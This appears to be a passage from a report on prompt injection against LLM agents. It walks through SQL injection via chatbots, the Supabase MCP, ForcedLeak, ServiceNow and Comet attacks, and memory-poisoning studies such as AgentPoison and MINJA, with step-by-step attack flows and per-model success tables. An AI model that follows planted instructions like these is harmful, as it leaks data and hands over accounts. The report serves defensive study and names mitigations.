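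In the stored attacks, the attacker put text in a job posting and waited for someone else to ask the chatbot about jobs. One posting made the chatbot reply that there were no jobs. The other made an SQL agent replace a named user's email address with the attacker's, then answer the original question without mentioning the posting. The attacker could then take over the account through ordinary password recovery. This second attack doesn't work on a chain, because a chain stops after one query.

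Pedro and colleagues repeated the attacks on restricted templates with six more models: GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, and the open models Llama 2, Vicuna, Guanaco and Tulu. Guanaco and Tulu were too unreliable to run as agents, but almost every attack worked on the other four. GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate, and the email replacement attack failed on it. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 did change the victim's email address, but then revealed the change in their answer or repeated the update endlessly. The researchers attribute these errors to difficulty with complex instructions.

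### Real applications and four defences

*Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed version of the study, reports that the email replacement had since worked on GPT-4 too. The researchers also hired two security analysts to attack locally installed copies of five open-source applications. Each analyst had up to three hours per application, and together they succeeded with nearly every attack that applied.

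Two applications were harder to attack because of how their developers had built them. Dataherald's ordinary code blocked commands that change data, which ruled out both the direct change and the email replacement. Na2SQL ran exactly one query per question, so a stored instruction couldn't trigger another. The researchers also trained a small model to generate attack prompts and gave it up to 40 tries for each attack. It succeeded in 11 of 23 cases, mostly against GPT-3.5, so an attacker could automate some of this work.

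There is less evidence of damage outside the laboratory. In *Words Become SQL* (2025), a later article for practitioners, the same researchers concede that public reports of customer databases destroyed this way remain rare. They suggest this is because companies disclose little and the technology is new. But they point to catalogued vulnerabilities in the frameworks, which had a history of running the model's SQL with minimal filtering.

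The 2023 study proposed four defences and tested them on an online bookshop with about two million reviews:

- **Read-only permissions.** The chatbot gets its own database connection, which can read tables but not change them.
- **Query rewriting.** A program replaces each sensitive table in the model's query with a smaller query that returns only the current user's rows.
- **Preloaded data.** The software puts the user's own records in the prompt before the chat starts, so the model doesn't need to query the database for them.
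- **A guard model.** A second language model, with no access to the database, inspects the results of each query and stops the process if they seem to contain an attack.

If Dana is logged in and the model writes the query for all names and addresses, rewriting turns it into this:

```sql
SELECT name, email
FROM (SELECT * FROM customers WHERE customer_id = 4127) AS own_rows;
```

The database runs the inner query first, so the outer query can only return Dana's own details, whatever she or an attacker typed. Row-level security would have the same effect inside the database.

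Together, the defences stopped all seven attacks, and most added almost no delay. Rewriting took about two milliseconds per query, while the guard took about 0.4 seconds, which increased response time by up to 20%. But the researchers tested the defences only on the attacks they had designed them for, not on adaptive attacks. Adaptive attacks matter most for the guard, because it is a second language model that an attacker can also try to mislead.

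The guard was also the only defence that stopped the falsified answer. That attack violated no permissions, because the chatbot was allowed to read the posting. In *Words Become SQL*, Pedro and colleagues report that the guard detected 99.55% of 1,120 malicious prompts, and so missed about five. An attacker who can submit unlimited postings needs only one that the guard misses. The detection rate also doesn't show how often the guard would block harmless results.

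### The same route to other web attacks

Three years after the first study, *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) extended the idea from SQL to seven other familiar attacks on websites. In most of them, the attacker's text passes through a model to older software that trusts the model's output. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue that the flaw is usually in that software and that the model gives the attacker a new way to reach it.

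They tested only one of these attacks, server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to contact an address the attacker can't reach directly. They rely on Pedro and colleagues for the SQL version.

Their test application, TicketOracle, answers questions about concerts. Its agent has one tool, which fetches any web address the model supplies. The same machine runs an administrative service that accepts requests only from the machine itself, so the agent can contact it but an outsider can't do so directly. In April 2026 they asked seven models to probe the machine for other services, read out private user records and change data. They also tried to change data through an address that returns an empty reply, and checked the server's log to see whether the request had arrived. Finally, they hid an instruction in a concert review. The table gives the number of successes in ten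 attempts.

| Model | Probe for services | Read private records | Change data | Change data, empty reply | Stored review, restricted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
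| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The application was equally insecure in every test, so the differences in results come from the models. A company that swapped GPT-5.2 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview would have gone from no successful data changes to ten out of ten without changing its code.

The scores are less precise than they look, because all ten attempts took place in one conversation, where the model could see its earlier replies. Claude's refusals shrank from long explanations to almost single words as the request was repeated. A score of 0 or 10 may therefore reflect a single decision that the model then repeated.

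TicketOracle also had a restricted version, whose prompt listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. This restriction stopped every direct attack on all seven models. For the stored attack, the planted review was written to look like a system update that had added the administrative address to the list. Llama followed the planted review every time, up from six times out of ten under the ordinary prompt, while GPT-oss never followed it, down from five times out of ten.

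Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the restrictions amplified the attack on Llama. That isn't certain, because they had also added text to the review to get past the restrictions. But the result shows that a list that exists only in the prompt is weak, since an attacker can write a sentence that claims to amend it.

They also tried techniques similar to those of Pedro and colleagues on the newer models, without success. Simple commands to ignore previous instructions no longer reliably changed the models' behavior. This and the clean records of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 suggest real progress since 2023. However, the researchers report no success rates for these attempts and didn't try to improve the prompts. In 2023, GPT-3.5 also refused the crudest request but complied with a refined version.

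### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Parameterised queries work because SQL has a grammar. The programmer fixes the structure of the command in advance, and a visitor's input can only supply a value within it, such as an order number.

In his post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads people to expect a similar fix. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the system to approve him for interview, and the model may follow that instruction. The CV can't be passed in purely as a value, as input to a SQL query can, because the model has to interpret the CV's words to score it.

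David C advises companies to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection, because attackers can reword their text to get past a filter. Companies can reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, but if the remaining risk is too high for a system, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

He also fears that companies will repeat the history of SQL injection with language models, but without ever getting a complete fix. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks didn't peak until around 2010, when SQL was already a core part of many websites. Safer defaults made the flaw rare only after a decade of breaches.

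Text-to-SQL adds a difficulty because the user's question determines the structure of the command, including which table it reads, which columns it returns and which conditions apply. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) includes parameterised queries among its countermeasures. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian agree that parameterised queries remain necessary wherever a user's value goes into a query, but consider them insufficient when the model writes the query itself. For example, the stranger's query for all names and addresses contains no value to separate from the command. Pedro and colleagues also rejected traditional SQL sanitisers because these tools check for input that has broken out of its place in a template, whereas here the model writes the whole statement.

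### Checking the query

David C's argument concerns the model's input, but the output here is SQL, which has the formal grammar that English lacks. Before a query runs, ordinary software can parse it and list every table, column and operation in it, however the attacker worded the request. The software can then reject anything that changes data or reads a forbidden table, and the database can run the rest under an account with few rights (covered in a later section). Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend this combination, and Dataherald's resistance to the write attacks supports it. Unlike a model's refusals, these checks don't change when the company switches models.

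This is a good defense against the destructive attacks, which account for four of the seven in the 2023 study, but the checks have to be complete. A PostgreSQL query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading, can call a function that changes data, so a filter that checks only the first word will miss it. Pedro and colleagues mention catalogued cases in which attackers got past tools that were supposed to be read-only.

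A safe query also doesn't establish who is asking. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a publicly documented case in which a shop's chatbot took an order number from the customer's message and passed it to a fixed lookup function. The model could not change the structure of the query, but nothing checked whether the order belonged to the person asking, so the chatbot gave out other customers' email and delivery addresses. A parameterised query would have returned the same records. The order numbers followed a predictable pattern, so an attacker could try one after another.

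Queries that are acceptable individually can reveal a secret when combined. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tax database that returns only totals. An attacker asks for the total tax paid in all regions, then for the total in all regions except North, where only one taxpayer lives. Subtracting the second total from the first gives that person's tax. Database researchers have long known about this attack, and their defenses include minimum group sizes and limits on the number of queries. An agent makes the attack easier because the attacker can state a broad goal and let the agent plan the queries.

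Wang and colleagues ran 3,075 tests on six data analysis agents, two of which were commercial services (Databricks and BigQuery). They looked for eight weaknesses, including this one and the use of a shared database account with more rights than the user has. They could exploit at least five of the eight in every system. Another of the weaknesses was uncontrolled resource use. For example, a request to compare every customer with every similar customer only reads data, but on a table of 30 million rows it can exhaust the database's memory.

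The hardest queries to judge are those that make a type of change the software is meant to allow. To let Dana update her email address in the chat, the shop's software has to permit an update to her row. The SQL is the same whether Dana asked for the change or the model followed an instruction in a delivery note.

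## Instructions hidden in records and messages

An attacker who hides an instruction in a delivery note doesn't have to contact the agent, whereas the thieves who took over Instagram accounts had to chat with Meta's assistant and Costello had to get messages to ServiceNow's agent. If the model follows the hidden instruction when an employee later asks about late parcels, the agent acts with the rights of that employee or of the service account.

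Checking identities doesn't prevent these attacks. The shop can make its staff log in with a password and a second factor, and the employee who asked about late parcels will pass because she is who she claims to be. The instructions that misdirect the agent come from someone else, who never had to log in as staff. In 2023, Pedro and colleagues used instructions in a job posting to make a chatbot change a user's email address, but they had built that chatbot for the experiment. In 2025, researchers found the same weakness in products already on the market.

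### A support ticket and a table of keys

Supabase hosts PostgreSQL databases for other companies' applications and publishes an MCP server, a program that lets an AI assistant run SQL on those databases. In mid-2025, General Analysis, an AI security company, set up a sample application on Supabase and used a customer's support ticket to extract secrets from it. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) quotes the core of General Analysis's report, and several companies have since described or reproduced the attack.

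The sample application was a help desk with three tables, which Tansive's *Runtime Defense Against Prompt Injection in Supabase MCP* lists. One held support tickets, another held the messages in each ticket, and the last held integration tokens, the keys that let the company's software log in to outside services. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* and Weights & Biases' *Defending against MCP prompt injection attacks* describe who could do what:

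| User | Access to the database | Bound by row-level security? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Creates tickets and messages, and sees only their own | Yes |
| Support worker | Reads and answers assigned tickets, but can't open the tokens table | Yes |
| Developer's AI assistant | Reads and changes every table | No |

The attacker filed a ticket as an ordinary customer. He addressed the developer's assistant by name and told it to read the tokens table and post the contents in the ticket as a new message. A support worker couldn't have carried out these instructions. The message had no effect until a developer, working in the code editor Cursor, asked the assistant to list the latest tickets.

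The assistant fetched the message, and the model followed the instructions in it. The model wrote two queries, one to read every row of the tokens table and one to insert those rows into the messages table under the attacker's ticket. When the attacker reloaded his ticket, he saw the keys. Row-level security let him see them because the new message belonged to his ticket. According to Tansive, he could then delete the message to remove the most visible trace.

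The database enforced its rules correctly. The assistant connected through the service role, which Supabase exempts from row-level security by design. Pomerium calls the result a classic confused deputy. If the assistant had connected under the support worker's role, the model could have written the same queries, but the database would have rejected the first one.

This was a demonstration designed by General Analysis, although several retellings, including *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, call it an incident or a leak. In the scenario, the attacker knows the name of the table and which assistant the staff use. A real outsider might know neither. But according to Pomerium, the assistant loads a description of the database's tables before it fetches the ticket, so an attacker could probably describe the kind of table he wanted and leave the model to find it.

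### Supabase's reply

Supabase responded in September 2025 with *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*. The company accepts that connecting an agent to a live database without further safeguards risks leaking data. It adds that this risk follows from how language models use tools and would apply to any company's database.

Supabase says that no customer had reported a leak through the MCP server and that the server doesn't bypass row-level security. The second claim is true only in a narrow sense. The database still applies its rules to every role that is subject to them, but the assistant in the demonstration used a role that isn't. Supabase concedes that the server had higher privileges in this case. Turning on row-level security would therefore not have protected a developer here.

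Supabase had already added several mitigations. A read-only mode blocks every query that changes data, and another setting limits the assistant to a single project. Developers can also choose which groups of tools the model gets. Supabase wrapped query results in a warning not to follow commands inside them, and checked that the attack no longer worked on less capable models, which are easier to mislead. It also experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. The company said the warnings and classifiers "reduced risk but did not eliminate it".

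A test in which a weaker model resists one known message is encouraging, but an attacker can rewrite the message to account for the warning. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian did this when they worded their planted review as an amendment to the list of permitted addresses.

Cursor and similar programs normally ask the user to approve each tool call. A developer who asked for a list of tickets and sees a query on the tokens table has a good chance of stopping the attack. *Systematization of Knowledge* suggests that monitoring software could flag the same mismatch, since no normal support task needs that table. Supabase recommends leaving approval on, but warns that people tire of it, that some approve everything automatically, and that part of a call may be off the screen when they approve it.

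Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data (the live records of real customers), but to use a test database or an anonymised copy. A test database would have made the demonstration harmless because it contains no real keys. But Supabase admits that many people who build software by prompting an AI model have no separate test database and work on the live one.

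The advice also doesn't help the shop, because its support agent has to find Dana's real parcel and can't do that with an anonymised copy. A later section covers safeguards for agents that need live records.

At the time, Supabase stressed that it only published the server's code and that others ran it. It has since begun to host the server itself, and its setup instructions now start by recommending a guide to the security risks. The message General Analysis used may no longer work, but Supabase doesn't claim to have fixed the underlying problem.

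### Three conditions for data theft

Willison uses the Supabase case to illustrate what he calls the lethal trifecta. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send information out. In the demonstration, the private data was the tokens table, the untrusted content was the ticket, and the agent could send information out by writing a message that the customer could open.

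A single MCP server supplied all of these. More often, according to Willison, users create the combination by connecting several servers. One might give the agent access to a customer database, another to incoming email and a third to the web. Each server could be reasonable by itself, and whoever wrote its documentation couldn't know which others a user would connect.

Supabase repeats Willison's conditions, then restates them in technical terms as a model that interprets natural language, the ability to call tools, and access to private data. The restatement is less useful because it describes almost any agent worth having and omits untrusted content and a way to send data out, the conditions a company has the best chance of removing.

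Willison's list is practical because an attack on an agent's data needs every item on it. He argues that removing one item is the only reliable defence, and that the easiest to remove is generally the agent's means of sending data out. He considers filters that catch only most attacks inadequate. In security, he writes, "99% is a failing grade", because attackers will keep looking until they find the remaining 1%.

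Read-only mode blocks the route General Analysis used to leak data, because the agent can no longer write to the ticket. Willison still considered the risk enormous in that mode, and Supabase calls prompt injection its "number one concern" even then. An assistant that can only read the database may have other tools that can send data out, such as one that fetches web pages. The reply on the employee's screen can also leak data, as a flaw in Salesforce showed in the same month.

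### ForcedLeak

Companies use Salesforce's software to keep records of customers and potential customers (leads). Its Agentforce platform lets them run AI agents on those records. On 28 July 2025, the security company Noma reported that a stranger could use a web form to steal a company's data through such an agent. The flaw, which Noma named ForcedLeak, has a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, according to The Hacker News (2025). Nytro's *ForcedLeak* (2025) reproduces Noma's full report.

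Many companies put a Salesforce form on their website, and whatever a visitor enters becomes a new lead. Most of the fields Noma examined accept only 40 or 80 characters, but the description field takes 42,000, so Noma put its instructions there. They looked like a list of questions from a prospective customer. The list included a harmless question, a request for the email addresses of the company's leads, and, last, a request for an image at the end of the reply.

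Later, an employee asked the agent to check this lead, answer the person's questions and draft an email with the results. The agent looked up the addresses and produced a reply containing the image, with the stolen data in the image's URL. To display an image, a browser requests it from the server named in its URL, so the data went to Noma's server without anyone clicking a link.

Salesforce had a defence against this, a policy that told browsers to load images only from approved domains. But the registration of one approved domain had expired, and Noma bought it for $5.

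The employee's request makes this case harder for a model than the Supabase one. The developer in Cursor had asked only for a list of tickets, so a command to copy secret keys was clearly out of place. The Salesforce employee had told the agent to answer the lead's questions, and one of those questions asked for the data that was stolen. Even a model that knew who had written every line would still have needed to judge that a lead isn't entitled to that answer. Ordinary software could remove the need for that judgement by enforcing a fixed rule that a reply to a lead may draw only on that lead's own record.

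Salesforce took back the expired domain and began to enforce a list of trusted web addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. A spokesperson told Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, that the patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. Willison prefers this kind of remedy, which blocks data from being sent out, though a model may still follow an instruction in a web form.

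However, the earlier list of approved domains had the same purpose, and it failed because nobody noticed that an entry had lapsed. The new list will also need to be checked for lapsed entries. Noma demonstrated ForcedLeak on a system it had set up for the research, and published the work on 25 September 2025, after Salesforce had released the patches.

### One agent recruits another

AppOmni found that giving very few tools to the agent that reads strangers' text does not always protect a company using ServiceNow, because agents there can pass work to one another. Costello, who made this finding, also discovered CVE-2025-12420, a separate flaw that let an outsider impersonate an employee.

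When an agent in ServiceNow's Now Assist product can't complete a task alone, coordinating software searches its team for another agent that can. By default, all agents that a company publishes to the same chat channel join one team and are visible to each other. According to AppOmni, customers often don't realise this.

Costello created a user account that could file tickets but not read other people's. He used it to file a ticket and, in the description, told any agent reading it to look up another ticket that his account couldn't open, copy that ticket's description into his, and then continue with the original task. He added that an agent unable to do this could look for other agents that could.

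An administrator then set a simple agent to work on the ticket. Its job was to read and categorise tickets. The coordinating software found a second agent on the team that could read, create and update records across a large group of tables. The confidential description ended up in the attacker's ticket, where he could read it because he owned the ticket. ServiceNow's own protection against prompt injection was enabled throughout.

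The agent here ran with the administrator's rights, not those of a service account. Now Assist agents normally run with the rights of the person who starts the conversation, which is safer than giving every agent the same broad access. If a junior employee who couldn't open the confidential ticket had triggered the same instruction, the platform's access rules should have stopped the agent too. But the administrator could open and change both tickets, so the rules allowed the agent to do the same. Running an agent under its user's identity limits the damage only to what that user is allowed to do, and staff who investigate problems tend to have broad rights.

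ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". There is no conventional fix, so each customer has to change its own settings.

AppOmni, which sells a monitoring product for these agents, recommends dividing them into teams that each handle one task, so that an agent that reads tickets can't call on a powerful one. It also recommends supervised mode, which makes the agent ask for confirmation before it uses a tool, for any tool that changes records or sends email. Costello got past this safeguard in the attack through CVE-2025-12420 by posing as the user, but here the confirmation request goes to the real administrator. She asked for help with one ticket and is now asked to approve copying another ticket into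 it, so she has a good chance of stopping the attack if she reads the request.

### A password reset needs no way out

Willison's conditions describe data theft, but an attacker can take over an account through an agent that doesn't meet all of them.

A delivery note might instruct the shop's agent to send the attacker a reset link for Dana's account. The note is untrusted content, but if the agent complies, the shop's own software emails him the link, so he doesn't need an image, a web request or a message to carry records out of the shop.

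The reset tool is arguably a way for data to leave the system, because it sends a secret link to a stranger. A company checking for such routes would probably examine web access, images and outgoing messages, but it could easily overlook a tool that sends only a standard email written by the company.

The objection doesn't apply to another of Costello's tests, in which the instruction in the ticket led an agent to give the administrator role to the attacker's user account. The agent changed one setting, and no secret had to leave the platform because the attacker already knew the account's password.

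Account takeover therefore requires only that the agent reads text an outsider can write and has a tool that changes who can log in or what they may do. Salesforce's patch would not help the shop, since the reset tool doesn't display images or contact untrusted web addresses. Supabase's read-only mode would stop an agent from changing the email address in Dana's record, but it applies only to the database, so the shop would have to restrict the reset tool separately.

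Willison was writing about stolen data, so a company that uses his list to decide whether an agent is safe should also ask about tools that grant access.

### Mailbox access as reset power

The shop could decide not to give any agent a reset tool. That may not be enough if an agent can read someone's email.

The company Brave, which makes a web browser, demonstrated why in the summer of 2025. It was planning an AI assistant that could browse on the user's behalf, and it examined a competitor, Perplexity's Comet. Comet's assistant can open pages and act on any website where the user is logged in. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe an attack that begins with a comment on the discussion site Reddit. The comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. When a user opened the page and asked Comet to summarise it, the assistant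 did the following:

1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and read her email address.
2. It went to a variant of Perplexity's web address where her existing login didn't apply, and asked for a one-time login code.
3. It opened Gmail, where she was already logged in, and read the code.
4. It posted her email address and the code as a reply to the attacker's comment.

The attacker could then log in to her Perplexity account. She had clicked on one button and did nothing after that.

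Perplexity's login system sent the login code to the right person. The request would have passed the check that Meta's recovery software lacked, which compares the address in a request with the one on file. But entering the code proves only that someone can read the mailbox, and in this case an agent following a stranger's instructions could read it too.

The same problem affects any service that lets people recover an account through an emailed link or code. A user who connects her mailbox to an agent to have her messages summarised also gives it the means to reset her accounts on those services. None of the services has agreed to this, and she may not have thought of it.

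How an attacker uses this power depends on the agent's other tools. If the agent can read email but can't browse, the attacker can request the reset himself on the service's public page. The agent then has to send him the code before it expires, so he needs a channel for receiving it, as in Brave's demonstration. If the agent can also browse, it could open the reset link itself and set a new password that the attacker had included in his hidden text, so it wouldn't have to send him anything. Chaikin and Sahib didn't demonstrate this variant, but it requires no abilities beyond the ones Comet's assistant used. A second factor outside the mailbox, such as a code from an app on the owner's phone, should stop both attacks.

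In a 2026 survey by the investment firm Menlo, quoted in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, and only 20% to their financial accounts. Many shops and social networks will reset a login with just an emailed link, though banks usually ask for more. So some people who refused an agent direct access to an account have probably given it indirect access through their email.

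Brave's attack was a proof of concept. Brave reported the vulnerability to Perplexity on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity made a first fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. A test on 13 August suggested that the vulnerability was fixed. After publishing the details on 20 August, Brave found that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack, and reported it again.

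Brave competes with Perplexity and had an interest in finding the flaw. But its researchers went on to test other AI browsers. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib call indirect injection "a systemic challenge" for all of these browsers. Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its browser, ChatGPT Atlas.

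Those recommendations include asking the user before any sensitive action and having separate software check each action against the user's request. Brave also suggests keeping agent browsing separate from ordinary browsing, with only the permissions the task needs. This last measure would have prevented the attack even if the model had obeyed the comment, because summarising a Reddit page doesn't require access to Gmail.

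### Cases from 2026

TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes an attack on ChatGPT that the security company Check Point demonstrated in 2026. ChatGPT runs code for a user in a container, an isolated workspace that belongs to that user's account. OpenAI had tried to keep data from leaving these containers by giving them no direct internet access and preventing containers of different accounts from contacting each other, but the attack got past these restrictions.

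The containers still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them all use one internal service that supplied it. Containers could also attach text to the items stored in that service. Check Point attached text from one account and could read it from another moments later. The researchers could send larger amounts of data by splitting them into pieces.

To use this, an attacker sends the victim a prompt or a shared conversation that tells her agent to look in the store during its next reply. The agent finds more instructions from the attacker there. In the demonstration, it fetched data from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it through the store to the attacker's session within a single turn. It also answered her question as usual, so she had no sign that anything was wrong.

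This is stronger evidence than the 2025 cases that it is hard to remove every route by which data can leave. ForcedLeak depended on a lapsed domain, which Salesforce could have found by checking its own list. Check Point used a feature of a service with a legitimate purpose, which OpenAI had introduced to avoid a riskier connection. The same route could presumably have carried login codes, since they arrive by email. The victim had to use something the attacker had sent her, so the attack is less automatic than one using a planted support ticket. OpenAI told Check Point that it had closed this path, but Check Point warns that other AI platforms may have a similar design.

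In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents within ten days, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI agent security*. One target was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browsing agent.

There are also signs that real attackers are attempting this. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to get AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments. The next month, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. The hidden text shows that someone is trying, but a user would lose money only if their agent could make payments, visited the site and followed the hidden instructions.

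The attacks on Supabase, Agentforce, Now Assist, Comet and ChatGPT were all demonstrations, so they don't establish that criminals have stolen customer records or accounts this way. But a company might not notice such a theft. In the Supabase scenario, the queries come from a legitimate account while a developer is at work, and the attacker can delete the message containing the keys after copying them. The logs would include the assistant's query to the tokens table, but someone would have to look for that query and trace it back to a customer's ticket.

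## Poisoned memory and knowledge bases

In the attacks on Supabase, Salesforce and Comet, the agent read a hidden instruction and followed it within the same task. An agent that keeps notes can store such an instruction and follow it weeks later in a different task, when nobody remembers the ticket or web page it came from.

### Two definitions and three stores

MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, defines *AI Agent Context Poisoning* as manipulating the context of an agent's language model to influence its responses or actions. This lets the attacker change the agent's behaviour persistently. ATLAS divides the technique into *Memory*, which covers changes that carry over into future chats, and *Thread*, which covers instructions that last for the rest of one conversation.

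OWASP's list of the ten main risks for agentic applications has a similar entry, ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning. One of its leaders writes in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) that an agent may carry untrusted input forward as well as process it. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, a security vendor's summary, describes attackers poisoning "RAG stores, memory, or context windows" to plant false knowledge or trigger harmful behaviour later. In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of texts for each question and adds the best matches to the context.

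The catalogues define context poisoning differently. MITRE describes it as something an attacker does by prompting the model, and has a separate entry for documents planted where an agent's tool will find them. OWASP's category, at least in the vendor's summary, also covers false information and the collection an agent searches. The broader definition suits the shop better because an attacker there could target any of three data stores.

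The agent's long-term memory contains notes it has written, such as that Dana wants parcels left with a neighbour. Some systems keep a separate memory for each user and others share one among all users, which determines whether one customer can poison another's chats.

The knowledge base contains texts the shop has collected, such as the returns policy, help articles and solved tickets. To poison it, an attacker has to get a text into the collection, for example by editing a wiki page that the shop copies or filing a ticket that the shop later adds to its examples.

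The current conversation's history contains every message and tool result so far. The software normally sends all of it to the model on each pass, so a planted passage reaches the model even if no search retrieves it. The passage usually disappears when the chat ends, but MITRE points out that a thread can continue over several sessions and that several people may share one.

### How a search picks an entry

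A memory or knowledge base soon becomes too long to include whole, so software selects a few entries for each question. An embedding model, usually a small neural network, turns every text into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The software compares the question's vector q with each entry's vector k by their cosine similarity:

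sim(q, k) = (q · k) / (‖q‖ × ‖k‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two vectors, so a vector's length doesn't affect the score. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The software returns the entries with the highest scores.

This example uses vectors of only two numbers. Suppose a customer asks the shop how to recover a forgotten password, and the question has the vector (4, 3), whose length is 5.

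| Entry in the knowledge base | Vector | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's text about password recovery | (12, 5) | 63 / (5 × 13) | 0.97 |
| Shop's article about password recovery | (3, 4) | 24 / (5 × 5) | 0.96 |
| Shop's opening hours | (−3, 4) | 0 / (5 × 5) | 0 |

If the software returns two entries, the model receives the attacker's text and the genuine article. If the shop then publishes two more articles that score 0.98 and 0.99, the attacker's text drops out of the results but stays in the knowledge base.

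Retrieval is only half of the attacker's task, because the model also has to act on what it receives. For any one later question,

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(acted on, if retrieved).

These requirements conflict. A text that closely resembles customers' questions will be retrieved often, but adding commands makes it resemble them less. Two research teams found different ways around this problem, and both tested their attack on the same medical agent.

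### AgentPoison

EHRAgent answers questions about patients by writing code that queries a hospital database. Its memory stores earlier questions, each with the reasoning and code used to answer it. For each new question, the agent retrieves the most similar records and gives them to the model as examples to imitate.

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang et al., 2024) assumes an attacker who can write a few records directly into an agent's memory. The attacker must also get a trigger, a short phrase they choose, into a user's question. The planted records pair questions containing the trigger with a harmful response, such as deleting a patient's data.

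A search program chose the trigger by swapping words and keeping the swaps that moved the vectors of questions with the trigger away from those of ordinary questions and closer to one another. A question with the finished trigger therefore lands in a part of the vector space that holds only planted records, almost regardless of what else it contains. Questions without the trigger still land among the genuine records, so the agent continues to work normally.

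EHRAgent starts with only four records in its memory, so few that nearly every attack worked. Chen and colleagues therefore added about 700 genuine records before planting two malicious ones. With GPT-3.5 as the model, the agent retrieved the planted records for 98.9% of questions containing the trigger. It produced the harmful action in 97.9% of the cases where retrieval succeeded, and the attack had its final effect for 58.3% of all questions with the trigger. On questions without the trigger, the agent answered correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 73.0% with a clean memory.

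The paper's abstract overstates its results. It claims an average attack success rate above 80% with less than 0.1% of the memory poisoned. The first figure fits the retrieval rate, which averaged 81.2% across three agents, but the attack took full effect in 62.6% of cases. Two poisoned records among 700 also amount to about 0.3% of the memory. In one configuration with Llama 3, EHRAgent produced the harmful action in only 21.5% of cases, yet the researchers counted a final effect in 65.6%. Since the action is supposed to cause the effect, this gap suggests that the final measure also picked up ordinary failures of a weaker model.

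Few outsiders can write to a hospital agent's memory or insert a trigger phrase into a doctor's question. The trigger is less of an obstacle in a public support chat, because the attacker can type it.

### MINJA

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, MINJA, that removes both requirements. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only ask questions and read the answers, so he relies on the agent to write the poisoned records. This works if all users share one memory.

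Suppose he wants questions about patient A to return the data of patient B. The attack has four stages:

1. He asks an ordinary question about A and adds a false claim that the hospital has moved A's data to B's number.
2. The agent believes him, writes reasoning that begins with the move, queries B's data, and stores the question and reasoning in memory.
3. He asks again with a shorter version of the claim. The agent retrieves its own earlier answer as an example and makes the same substitution. He repeats this until nothing of the claim is left.
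4. Memory now contains a normal question about A, followed by reasoning that leads to B. When someone else asks about A, the agent retrieves this record and imitates it.

The shortening solves the retrieval problem by leaving no surplus text in the final record. A record with the full claim would look unlike a genuine question and score lower in the search.

Dong and colleagues used GPT-4 and two hospital datasets. For each of nine pairs of patients from MIMIC-III and nine pairs of drugs from eICU, they mixed 15 attack questions with 50 ordinary ones. The agent produced the false reasoning for 95.6% of the attack questions about patients and 98.5% of those about drugs. Afterwards, 57.0% of new questions about the victim patient led to the wrong patient, and 90.0% of questions about the targeted drug led to the wrong drug. Accuracy on unrelated questions changed by less than one percentage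 point on average.

The attack needed far more poison than AgentPoison did. EHRAgent began with four genuine records and stored every answer. Even if we count only the last version of each attack question, 15 of the 69 records, more than a fifth, were poisoned.

A shop could prevent this attack by giving each customer a separate memory. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could hijack another user's account and poison the memory from there. That may matter in a hospital, where the attacker wants to influence a doctor's future decisions, but someone who has already taken over Dana's shop account has little reason to poison its memory.

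### Retests with fuller memories

The original study gives reason for caution about its headline rates. Dong and colleagues kept the number of attack questions fixed and varied the number of ordinary questions for three pairs in each dataset. The table shows the share of later questions on which the attack succeeded.

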